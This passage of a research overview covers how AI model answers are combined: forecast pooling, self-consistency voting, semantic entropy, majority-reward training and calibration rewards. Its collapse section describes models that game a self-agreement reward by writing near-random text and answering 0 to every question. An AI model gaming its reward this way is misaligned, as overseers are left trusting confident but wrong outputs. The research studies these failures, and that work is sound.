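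| | Does the policy cover the damage? (p) | Was the claim in time? (q) | Should the insurer pay? (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Model 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most models judge that each of the two conditions for payment is met, but most also reject the payment. These majority judgments are inconsistent even though each model's own judgments are consistent. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

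The problem is not limited to majority voting. In 2002, Christian List and Philip Pettit proved a general impossibility theorem for groups of two or more judges who vote on at least p, q and "p and q", together with their negations. Each judge answers every question, never contradicts herself, and accepts whatever follows from her answers. No voting procedure can guarantee group answers with the same properties and also satisfy three conditions:

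- It works for every possible combination of such individual answers.
- It treats all judges equally, so exchanging their names changes nothing.
- The group's answer to a question depends only on the judges' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

To get consistent answers to every question, a group therefore has to give up at least one condition. One option is to vote only on the premises, p and q, and derive the conclusion from the results. The insurer then pays, even though models 2 and 3 both answered that it should not. This gives up the third condition, because the answer on payment no longer depends on the votes about payment.

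Alternatively, the group can vote only on payment. The insurer then refuses, but neither reason it could give the customer has majority support. Saying the policy doesn't cover the damage would override models 1 and 2, and saying the claim was late would override models 1 and 3. The insurer can avoid overriding a majority only by leaving both questions unanswered.

The choice also affects which mistakes the insurer makes. Suppose each model is right about each condition 80% of the time, and all errors are independent. When a customer is entitled to payment, deciding by premises approves the claim about 80% of the time, and deciding by conclusion about 70%. When exactly one condition holds, deciding by premises wrongly approves about 9% of claims, and deciding by conclusion about 7%. Deciding by premises therefore approves more valid claims but also more invalid ones. A customer who learns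 only the final decision can't tell that it depended on this choice.

Averaging the models' answers avoids the contradiction. If we count each yes as 1 and each no as 0, the average probabilities are 2/3 for p, 2/3 for q and 1/3 for "p and q". A single probability distribution can have all three values. The contradiction appears only when somebody rounds each of them to yes or no. The insurer has to pay or refuse, but it doesn't have to round its views on the two conditions.

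### Coherent parts, incoherent whole

Any average of coherent forecasts is also coherent, because the set of coherent forecasts is convex. This result holds only if every forecaster answers every question, but many AI systems give each question to only one model to save time and money.

In one of Kotawala's tests, four models each estimated the probability that the largest stock market launch by a US AI startup in 2026 would come from a different sector. Together the sectors covered every possibility, but no model knew about the other three. They answered 0.39, 0.73, 0.67 and 0.71, which add up to 2.50 instead of 1. A single probability between 0 and 1 is always coherent, so checking each model alone would not have found the problem.

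Kotawala proves that combining coherent answers from different models guarantees a coherent whole only if no logical relation connects one model's questions to another's. For example, one model could safely handle questions about an election while another handles questions about the weather. If their questions are logically related, each model's answers can be coherent on their own but conflict when combined.

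If every model answers every question, the linear pool of coherent forecasts is also coherent. The logarithmic pool may not be if we apply it to each question separately. Suppose one forecast gives three possible outcomes probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The linear pool is 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, which adds up to 1. The logarithmic pool of each outcome is 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, which adds up to 0.9.

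A linear pool of whole forecasts can even preserve some of the disagreement. Suppose one forecaster gives two events a probability of 0.9 each, another gives them 0.1 each, and both consider the events independent. Their probabilities that both events will happen are 0.81 and 0.01. The averages are 0.5 for each event and 0.41 for both. If both forecasters had given each event 0.5, the average for both events would have been 0.25. The higher figure reflects that the same forecaster is likely to be right about both events. This trace of the disagreement is lost if the system keeps only the averages for the single events.

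To measure how often conflicts arise, Kotawala had Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B each answer whole sets of related questions. Projection made each model's answers coherent. For each question, the system then used one randomly chosen model's answer, so any remaining conflict came from mixing the models. This produced 1,876 mixed sets.

| Relation between the questions | Incoherent sets |
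|---|---|
| Exactly one of several outcomes happens | 94% |
| An event and its negation | 66% |
| A, B and "A or B" | 43% |
| A, B and "A and B" | 33% |

The first two relations require an exact total, which answers from different models rarely produce. The other two only set upper and lower limits. For an event and its negation, the random choice should have picked the same model twice in about a quarter of cases. Those cases can't conflict, so 66% is close to the maximum of about 75%.

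Better models had smaller conflicts but not fewer. With Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, the mean residual fell from 0.118 to 0.072, but 98% of the sets with several outcomes were still incoherent. Differences between models are not the only cause, because when four separate runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced the four models, between 22% and 60% of the residual remained, depending on the relation.

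Kotawala also tried three remedies that rely on language models, using sets where exactly one outcome happens. The first let the models search the web, the second showed them the full list of outcomes, and the third used another model to combine their answers. Without a remedy, the mean residual was 0.260 on the 30 sets used for the first two and 0.214 on the 100 sets used for the third.

| Remedy | Mean residual afterwards | Sets with a residual above 0.05 | Sets that got worse |
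|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 0.283 | 87% | 67% |
| Full list of outcomes | 0.066 | 53% | 17% |
| A further model combines the answers | 0.028 | 15% | 7% |
| Projection | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Web search probably failed because it gave each model more evidence about its own outcome but none about the alternatives. The other two reduced the problem considerably but did not eliminate it. Kotawala acknowledges that the comparison favours projection, which was given the logical rules directly while the models had to infer them. In another test, a strong reasoning model that could query the specialists repeatedly before answering produced no incoherent sets in 200 attempts, but it needed almost seven calls per outcome.

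Removing the residual is also a poor measure of success. On a separate group of questions, projection lowered the average Brier score from 0.220 to 0.208, while asking one model for all the related probabilities together lowered it to 0.153. The questions came from the 2024 study by Paleka and colleagues, so some of the outcomes may have been in the newer models' training data. Still, the difference is large, and it makes sense that a model gives better answers when it is given the alternatives together than when somebody adjusts its numbers later.

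Kotawala suggests using the residual to decide when a system should repair its forecasts or alert a person. A threshold of about 0.15 flagged a quarter of the cases, including 91% of those where incoherence was most costly to someone betting on the forecasts. But the study measures that cost by comparing the original forecasts with the projected ones, so the threshold identifies only cases where projection makes a difference.

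A projected forecast can also be, in Kotawala's words, "confidently wrong on the very inputs where its components disagree most". In the stock market example, projection subtracts about 0.37 from each probability to bring the total down to 1. The sector that started at 0.39 ends up below 0.02, so the system treats it as almost impossible, even though no model had assigned it such a low probability.

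## Does a model that keeps giving the same answer know the answer?

Averaging works for probabilities, but many questions call for a name, a number or a choice between options. For these, developers often sample several answers from one model and take the most common, a method called self-consistency. They also use the share of samples that agree as a measure of confidence. Both uses work on many tasks, but a model can give the same wrong answer as consistently as it gives a correct one.

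### Voting on answers and measuring their spread

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a word other than the most probable one, so repeated runs can reason differently and reach different answers. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that uses this variation. The method is to prompt the model to reason step by step, sample many responses, and choose the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning that led to it.

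In one example from Wang and colleagues, a model is asked how far apart Henry's two stops are on a 60-mile bike trip, if the first is after 20 miles and the second is 15 miles before the end. When the model always picked the most probable word, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled responses reached the correct answer, 25, with different reasoning. On a set of school maths problems, taking the most common answer from 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%. The hypothesis behind the method is that different correct lines of reasoning lead to the same answer, while mistakes lead to a variety of answers. Wang and colleagues also found that agreement among the samples was highly correlated with accuracy on these problems, and suggested treating low agreement as a sign that the model does not know the answer.

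A vote requires answers that a program can match, which is difficult when the answers are sentences. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, therefore group the samples by meaning before measuring their spread. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model checks. If p(c) is the total probability of the answers in group c, the semantic entropy is

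−Σ p(c) log p(c)

Semantic entropy is zero when all the answers mean the same thing, and it grows as they spread over more meanings. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Grouping the first two gives 0.33, which better reflects how little doubt there is.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested the measure on 30 combinations of models and tasks. The paper used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without the grouping. The grouping can also go wrong. When a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in some runs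 and "1 October 1998" in others, the method counted two meanings and wrongly rated the model as uncertain.

### Errors that never vary

Both methods rely on a model varying its answers when it is unsure. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each. It always gets 80 right, guesses at random on 12, and gives the same wrong answer every time on the other 8. A single run gets 83 right on average, including three lucky guesses. A vote among five runs also averages 83, because a vote among random guesses is another random guess. If we accept only unanimous answers, nearly all the guesses drop out, and 80 of the remaining 88 answers are right, or 91%. Asking 500 times instead of five would not improve on that, because the eight fixed errors would still be unanimous.

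Repeated sampling estimates how often a model gives each answer to one prompt at one temperature. More samples make the estimate more precise, but they cannot show whether the most common answer is true. A developer can also make the answers agree by lowering the temperature, since a model that always picks the most probable word will nearly always repeat itself, whether its evidence is strong or weak.

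Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not help when a model has learned a misconception from its training data. The method targets answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, as when a model asked about the cancer drug sotorasib gives the right protein variant in one run and a wrong one in the next.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the errors that semantic entropy misses. They call an error self-consistent if the model's default answer and 15 random samples are all wrong and all mean the same thing. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 on self-consistent errors in science questions and 0.88 on other errors. Across all eight combinations of model and data set, AUROC ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the rest.

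The low scores largely follow from the definition. An error that never varies has almost no entropy, so any right answer that varies a little looks more suspicious. Detectors based on other signals also struggled, which is more informative. A classifier trained on Llama's internal activations (the numbers it computes while answering) scored 0.79, down from 0.92, so these errors resembled right answers inside the model as well. Tan and colleagues also compared nine models of different sizes. The larger models made far fewer varying errors, but about as many self-consistent ones or slightly more.

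Newer models have the same problem. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions about finance, then repeated them with changes such as different wording, another language or reordered options. Of all the errors, 60% had a consistency score of at least 0.8 out of 1. In more than three quarters of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

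The 60% sounds worse than it is, because almost 90% of all answers were that consistent. Had consistency been unrelated to accuracy, about 90% of the errors would have been in that group too. The error rates, calculated from the study's counts, show how much the score helps:

| Consistency score | Share of answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or higher | 90% | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 10% | 33.7% |
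| All answers | 100% | 8.7% |

Keeping only the consistent answers cuts the error rate by a third, but asking the same questions more times is unlikely to expose the errors that remain.

It is harder to measure what share of a model's errors are persistent. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that process mortgage applications, presents each question with two different sets of documents. Models that answered a question wrong with the first set were 3.0 to 10.7 times more likely to answer it wrong with the second, depending on the model. For GPT-5.5, the figure was 6.8. The study concludes that the overwhelming majority of errors come from false beliefs, not chance.

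These ratios can't support that conclusion, because some questions are harder than others. In the example with 100 questions, an error on one run makes an error on the next run 32 times more likely. If the model got the eight questions with fixed errors right, the ratio would still be 30, even though every remaining error would be a random guess. To distinguish fixed errors from random guesses, we need to know whether the model repeats the same wrong answer.

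### Voting on hard questions

A vote across runs favours whichever answer the model gives most often. Suppose a model is right in 60% of runs on one question and 40% on another, and always gives the same wrong answer otherwise. A vote among nine runs raises the chance of a right answer to 73% on the first question and lowers it to 27% on the second, so the average stays at 50%.

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered every question 64 times. A vote among the samples was less accurate than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Voting still raised average accuracy, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because it helped a lot on a smaller number of questions.

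Most of this harm comes from losing lucky guesses. If 10% of runs give the right answer, voting over many runs cuts the chance of being right from 10% to almost zero. Voting therefore lowers accuracy on nearly every question where the model's most common answer is wrong, unless the model never gives the right one. Qwen's vote was wrong on 63% of the questions, not much more than the 56.6% where voting lowered accuracy. The occasional right answers were unreliable, but they were a sign of uncertainty, and a system that reports only the winning answer removes that sign.

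Keeping the vote counts would have helped less than one might hope. Bahuguna grouped the questions by the share of runs that gave the most common answer:

| Share of runs that agreed | Qwen's vote was right | Llama's vote was right |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 50% to 75% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 75% to 100% | 52.5% | 28.6% |

High agreement across runs was some evidence of accuracy for Qwen but none for Llama, whose single answers were barely better than chance. The probability a model gives its final answer was no substitute for comparing runs. When one of Qwen's runs contradicted its usual answer, the model typically gave the letter it chose at least 780 million times the probability of the next-best option. The reasoning has probably settled the answer by then, so the uncertainty appears only when we compare several chains of reasoning.

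Larger models can also give the same answer repeatedly without good reason. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from three GPT-4.1 models. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and a mathematics competition. Agreement and accuracy were positively correlated in every comparison, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59.

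GPT-4.1 itself was the most consistent of the three. On the science questions, at least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Its error rate over all cases was 52%, so keeping only the answers with high agreement hardly reduced errors. In a small follow-up with 48 questions, this selection reduced the error rate from 37% to 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 42% to 36% for the larger and more consistent Claude Opus 4.7. Some answer keys may be wrong, which would make confident errors look more common than they are.

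Part of the agreement came from the position of the options. Ding ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 48 questions, with the options in their original order and in two random orders. GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in all three orders for 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's for only 35%. Both models chose the last option in about 15% of cases, although it was right in a quarter of all cases. A model can therefore answer "C" in 50 out of 50 runs partly because of that option's position. A developer who repeats an identical prompt would miss this uncertainty unless they shuffled the options between runs.

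### Does reasoning make mistakes more alike?

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They also differ from older models in many other ways, so comparing the two groups can't isolate the effect of reasoning. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) avoids this problem by using Qwen3, an open model whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The study tested two sizes of Qwen3, each with reasoning on and off, and four other models. Each of these eight setups answered 1,171 problems eight times, giving 74,944 samples.

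Whether a vote succeeds often depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. If three of eight runs are right and the other five give five different wrong answers, the right answer wins. If those five match, it loses. Althoubi measures this with a collision index, the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem, drawn at random from the samples, are identical. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the particular wrong answer a, the index is

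C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

For the wrong answers A, A, A and B, the share of pairs that match is (3 × 2 + 1 × 0)/(4 × 3) = 0.5. It would be 1 if all four wrong answers were identical and 0 if all four were different.

The table shows the average index for each of the five sets of problems and the share of problems at risk, meaning those where fewer than half of the samples are right. The first three sets are mathematics with open answers, and the last two are multiple choice.

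| Problems | Model size | Collision index, reasoning off → on | Problems at risk, reasoning off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.38 → 0.51 | 11% → 3% |
| MATH-500 | 32B | 0.30 → 0.49 | 12% → 3% |
| AIME | 8B | 0.14 → 0.26 | 80% → 17% |
| AIME | 32B | 0.10 → 0.19 | 79% → 14% |
| AMC | 8B | 0.22 → 0.25 | 31% → 6% |
| AMC | 32B | 0.16 → 0.59 | 31% → 5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8B | 0.65 → 0.77 | 47% → 34% |
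| GPQA Diamond | 32B | 0.61 → 0.74 | 39% → 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 0.60 → 0.75 | 21% → 15% |
| MMLU-Pro | 32B | 0.59 → 0.77 | 19% → 11% |

With reasoning on, wrong answers matched more often in all ten comparisons. If reasoning had no effect, the chance of all ten going this way would be about 1 in 1,000, though the comparisons are not fully independent because they involve only two sizes of one model. The model gets fewer problems wrong with reasoning on, and those it still gets wrong may be the ones with a tempting wrong answer. To account for this, Althoubi repeated the test on problems where the model made at least two errors in both modes. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, by a median of 0.12.

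Reasoning also made the share of problems at risk 2.7 times smaller on average, from 37% to 14%. Althoubi finds that the two effects on the benefit of voting roughly cancel. On MATH-500, a vote among eight samples removed a quarter of the errors, both for the four models that reasoned and for the four that did not. Accuracy rose less for the reasoning models (1.1 percentage points against 3.5) because they had far fewer errors left to correct. On the other four sets, the vote removed 16% of the errors for the reasoning models and 9% for the others. On problems where only a minority of samples were right, the vote found the right answer less often with reasoning (10% against 14%), but this difference was not statistically significant.

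Reasoning may raise the collision index without making any mistake worse, by removing careless slips, which vary, and leaving misconceptions that produce the same wrong answer each time. Suppose that without reasoning a model gives two right answers and the wrong answers A, A, A, B, C and D. If reasoning corrects B, C and D, five answers are right and the other three are all A. The index rises from 0.2 to 1, even though the vote changes from A to the right answer. The experiment does not test this explanation.

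The errors that remain are somewhat harder to spot, however. On MATH-500, agreement's AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.92 to 0.94 with reasoning and about 0.95 without it. On the other sets, it was 0.81 to 0.83 with reasoning and 0.87 to 0.89 without it. Agreement was therefore a slightly worse guide with reasoning, but still a good one. Althoubi suggests that concentrated errors also explain why agreement failed in Bahuguna's experiment, but neither model there was a reasoning model, so something other than reasoning must have made their errors agree.

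Giving more weight to confident samples did not improve the vote. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods, each with eight models and five sets of problems, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time.

### Using agreement to decide which answers to trust

A vote uses agreement to choose an answer, but agreement can also help decide which answers to accept and which to check. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) compared the two uses for AI agents that search a collection of documents before answering. Four models each answered 200 questions ten times, for 8,000 runs in total. The last column of the table is calculated from the others and gives the vote's approximate accuracy on questions where the three runs did not all agree.

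| Model | One run | Vote among three runs | All three runs agree | Share of questions where they agree | Vote on the other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% | 70% |

Voting added at most two percentage points. Accepting an answer only when all three runs agreed added 6 to 14 points for three of the models, but only about one for Gemini. Mehta explains the small gain from voting by noting that an early wrong step can commit an agent to a wrong path, so its errors repeat. The small number of runs may also matter, since Wang and colleagues used 40. The example with 100 questions shows why a filter can work where a vote fails. When the model is guessing, a vote still picks one of the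 guesses, while a filter removes them because they disagree.

The filter's gain requires leaving 35% to 46% of the questions unanswered, even though the vote would have been right on most of them. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do and whether somebody can check the unanswered questions. Agreement partly reflects how easy a question is. After Mehta adjusted for difficulty, it still predicted accuracy for three of the four models, but not for Claude. Either way, agreement can help a user who only wants to know which answers to check. On a smaller set of questions, it also detected failures better than the models' stated confidence did. For three models, agreement had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.74, while stated confidence scored between 0.48 and 0.55, about the same as guessing.

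Agreement can also save computation. In Ding's data, stopping as soon as a consensus emerged used 60% fewer samples with the same error rate. Bahuguna's models stopped after eight samples if at least three quarters of the answers agreed, which gave almost the same accuracy as always taking 64 samples and used 63% to 71% as many. Such a rule only has to predict the result of the full vote, so it works even when that result is wrong.

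The filter helps least with errors that an agent makes the same way every time. Mehta counted an error as consistent if the ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions and the majority answer was wrong. By this measure, 61% of Claude's errors were consistent, compared with 25% of Llama's. Some of these were only differences in spelling between the model's answer and the official one. Claude was more accurate overall, but a larger share of its errors came without the disagreement between runs that would have revealed them.

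## What happens when a model is trained to agree with itself?

Voting leaves the model unchanged, so it has to sample many answers again for the next question. Developers can avoid this by using reinforcement learning to train the model to give the majority answer straight away. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce responses that were rewarded. During training, the model answers each question several times, and each response gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. Developers don't have to supply correct answers, which are expensive to collect and sometimes unknown, but the reward measures only agreement.

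### How a 40% answer takes over

Suppose a model gives the wrong answer A in 40% of its samples, the right answer in 35%, and various other answers in 25%. With enough samples A wins the vote, so training makes A more likely, and A wins the next vote by more. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculate how far one update can go. If the majority answer has a share of p, a full update raises it to

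kp/(kp + 1 − p)

where k is greater than 1 and depends on how freely training may change the model. The update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by k and shrinks all other answers in proportion. With k = 2, the shares develop as follows:

| Full updates | Wrong answer A | Right answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 57.1% | 25.0% | 17.9% |
| 3 | 84.2% | 9.2% | 6.6% |
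| 5 | 95.5% | 2.6% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Agreement rises from 40% towards 100% while accuracy falls from 35% towards 0. He et al. prove that the majority answer's share approaches 100% if the same answer keeps winning and every update raises its share. The updates must also not fade out, or the share could level off below 100%. With only 16 samples per vote, the right answer would win about four votes in ten here by luck, but the wrong answer, A, would win more often, so the average update still favours A.

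The same process helps when the most common answer starts out right. Suppose the right answer leads by 40% to 35% on 70 out of 100 questions, and a wrong answer leads by the same margin on the other 30. A single sample is right 38.5% of the time before training and 70% afterwards. A vote among the untrained model's samples would also have reached 70%. But repeated sampling before training would have shown that the model was unsure about all 100 questions, whereas afterwards it gives the same answer every time, including on the 30 it gets wrong.

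### Why wrong votes often do little harm at first

This calculation treats each question separately, but one set of weights produces all the answers. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, cite an earlier experiment with majority rewards, known as TTRL, in which the model's single answers after training were more accurate than its majority vote had been before training. Sharpening each question's existing majority can't produce that result.

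Their explanation is that a question has very little influence on its own answer. Each training update combines the changes from a batch of questions, and with 64 or more questions in a batch, each accounts for less than 1% of the change in its own output. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them.

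Wrong votes cancel out in this way only if they push the model in different directions. Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting correct rewards. They compared the resulting update with one based on true answers, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random left the value at about 1. Flipping the same share by a single rule, which penalized long correct responses and rewarded short incorrect ones, reduced it to 0.29, and flipping 31% this way reduced it to −0.13.

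Majority training also corrected some wrong majorities on questions outside the training set. Of 134 hard mathematics problems, 66 had a wrong majority at the start, and 13 of those had a right one after 20 updates, about three times as many as resampling alone would change. On the full test of 500 problems, majority training raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on true answers raised it to 84.5%. On the training questions, the gap between agreement and accuracy grew from 9 to 15 percentage points with majority training but hardly changed with true answers.

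### Collapse

In longer runs, accuracy often falls. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on three sets of problems. At first the model improved about as fast as it did when trained on true answers. On the largest set, with 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then fell sharply, while training on true answers continued to help. As accuracy fell, the reward for matching the majority answer jumped, because the model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

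A model rewarded for agreeing with itself can earn the highest possible reward by giving every question the same answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from a model trained on science questions. Asked how much sucrose a solution needs, the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams and then gave 0 as its final answer. Asked for the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. Both responses earned full reward because the final answer in every other sample was also 0.

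A habit of answering 0 affects all questions in the same way, so a large batch would not cancel out the error. This may reconcile the collapses with Wilson and colleagues' results. Wilson and colleagues also stopped measuring after about 5,100 questions, while the model in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment peaked after roughly 6,400 to 9,600, although the models and settings differ.

He and colleagues tried many settings, and performance eventually degraded under nearly all of them. Even the most stable run collapsed after about 1,000 updates. The size of the training set mattered more. Over 600 updates, runs with 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. In one test, they chose 32 problems for which nearly all of the model's initial majority answers were wrong. The model soon agreed with itself on wrong answers to all 32, yet it improved on two other mathematics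 tests. A developer could therefore see benchmark scores rise even though the model had become certain of its wrong answers to the training questions.

Agreement can also rise without any collapse. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a model to agree with itself on competition problems. The share of its answers that matched the majority answer rose much faster than when it was trained on true answers. Accuracy stopped improving once that share neared its maximum.

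Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping early, using a small set of questions with known answers to find the peak. This works, but the method still needs some correct answers, which it was meant to do without. If none are available, a sudden jump in agreement would be a reason to stop and inspect the outputs.

### Keeping minority answers alive

Another remedy is to reward exploration, which here means anything that keeps the model's answers varied. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, worked out how strong such a reward must be. Suppose a response earns an extra c × ln(1/s), where s is the share of samples with the same answer. Close to collapse, a typical group of G samples has G − 1 copies of the leading answer and one different answer. The leading answer earns 1 + c ln(G/(G − 1)), and the other earns c ln G. The rare answer therefore earns more when

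c > 1/ln(G − 1)

For groups of eight, the threshold is about 0.51. In an experiment with 128 mathematics problems, the measured threshold was between 0.45 and 0.6. Many training algorithms rescale the rewards within each group, and a bonus added after the rescaling has to be two to three times as large.

With the bonus at c = 0.6, almost no problems collapsed onto one answer, compared with 66% to 79% without it. The bonus also preserved more right answers, with at least one of 32 samples correct on 71% of the problems, compared with 56% without it. But it removed most of the gain in single-answer accuracy, which rose from 35.4% before training to 48.1% without the bonus and only 36.5% with it.

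Preserved answers are useful only if there is a way to select them. A separate model choosing among 32 samples reached 56.9% accuracy with the bonus, 52.6% without it, and 60.3% when the samples came from the untrained model. Training for agreement therefore did more harm than good here for a developer with a good way to choose between answers. However, the test put the method at an unusual disadvantage, because Hwang and Hwang had selected problems so that the initial majority answer was wrong on half of them.

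Exploration alone also cannot correct a wrong majority. Hwang and Hwang prove that, for a single question considered in isolation, a bonus that treats all answers alike never changes their order. In the example with answer A, the bonus could keep the right answer at a substantial share but could not put it ahead.

Other methods treat disagreement differently. Yang and colleagues reduce the influence of questions on which the samples have become too similar. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes TTRL-Guard, a safeguard meant to intervene before a wrong majority becomes fixed. In *Learning from Consensus and Disagreement*, Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026) use minority answers as examples of what the model should avoid, but penalize them only mildly because some may be right. Averaged over five mathematics tests, their method was more accurate than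 plain majority rewards by 1.8 points on one model and 4.7 on another, but it does not preserve doubt.

Training can also reward something other than the majority vote. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) rewards responses whose intermediate steps already point to their final answer, which makes it harder for a model to get rewarded for a last-minute answer of 0. *SIMIT* (Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos, 2026) has a model that works with images write its own practice questions. The model fixes each answer before it creates the matching image. Training on these examples improved scores across 17 tests by an average of 6.4%, compared with 0.6% for majority rewards.

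### Looking for truth through coherence

Some researchers use logical relations instead of votes to find out what a model knows. In 2022, Burns and co-authors introduced contrast-consistent search, which looks for a signal of truth in a model's internal activations. For each yes-or-no question, they feed the model one version that ends in "yes" and one that ends in "no". A simple classifier, called a probe, turns the activations for the two versions into probabilities p and q. Its training minimizes

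(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

The first term is the negation check. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would pass that check, so the second term penalizes uncertainty. Answers of 0.5 to both a statement and its negation receive a penalty of 0.25, while answers of 1 and 0 receive none, regardless of the evidence. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probes were on average about four percentage points more accurate than the models' direct answers.

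Farquhar, Varma and co-authors showed in 2023 that properties other than truth can also satisfy these conditions. Suppose half of the questions end with the word "banana" and half with "shed". A probe could give "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0 for every "banana" question, and do the reverse for every "shed" question. Its loss would be zero because the two probabilities always add up to 1 and are never in between 0 and 1, but it would have no information about which answers are correct. The researchers prove that such a probe exists for any yes-or-no property of the questions. When they added such words to real questions, the method often produced a probe that detected the words instead of the truth. In another test, the probe detected the opinion of a character mentioned in the prompt.

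Internal coherence maximization, which Wen and co-authors proposed in 2025, searches for a set of labels that fit together. It scores a set by how well the model can predict each label from all the others, minus a penalty for logical contradictions. The penalty helps exclude trivial solutions, such as giving every example the same label. Models trained on the resulting labels did about as well as models trained on the reference labels at checking mathematics solutions, judging truthfulness and comparing the helpfulness of responses.

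The method can only find concepts that are already salient in the model. When Wen and co-authors tested it on an invented preference for poems that mention the sun, it did no better than chance. It also has to fit many examples into a single prompt, which rules out long texts. And a misconception that affects many of the model's answers could produce wrong labels that predict each other very well.

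Success on standard tests may not carry over to the cases where these methods would be most useful. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) warns that such tests probably overstate how well the methods work. For example, someone might use these methods to detect an AI system breaking the law in ways that people would miss. Nobody would have correct labels for those cases, so the method could fail without anyone noticing.

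### Rewarding accurate doubt

When correct answers are available, training can reward a model for knowing how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and its reward is

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The second term is the squared error that the Brier score averages. If an answer has a probability p of being correct, the best confidence to state is p, and the expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². Because p² grows with p, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance.

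Not every proper scoring rule works here. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being correct would earn about −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

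| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

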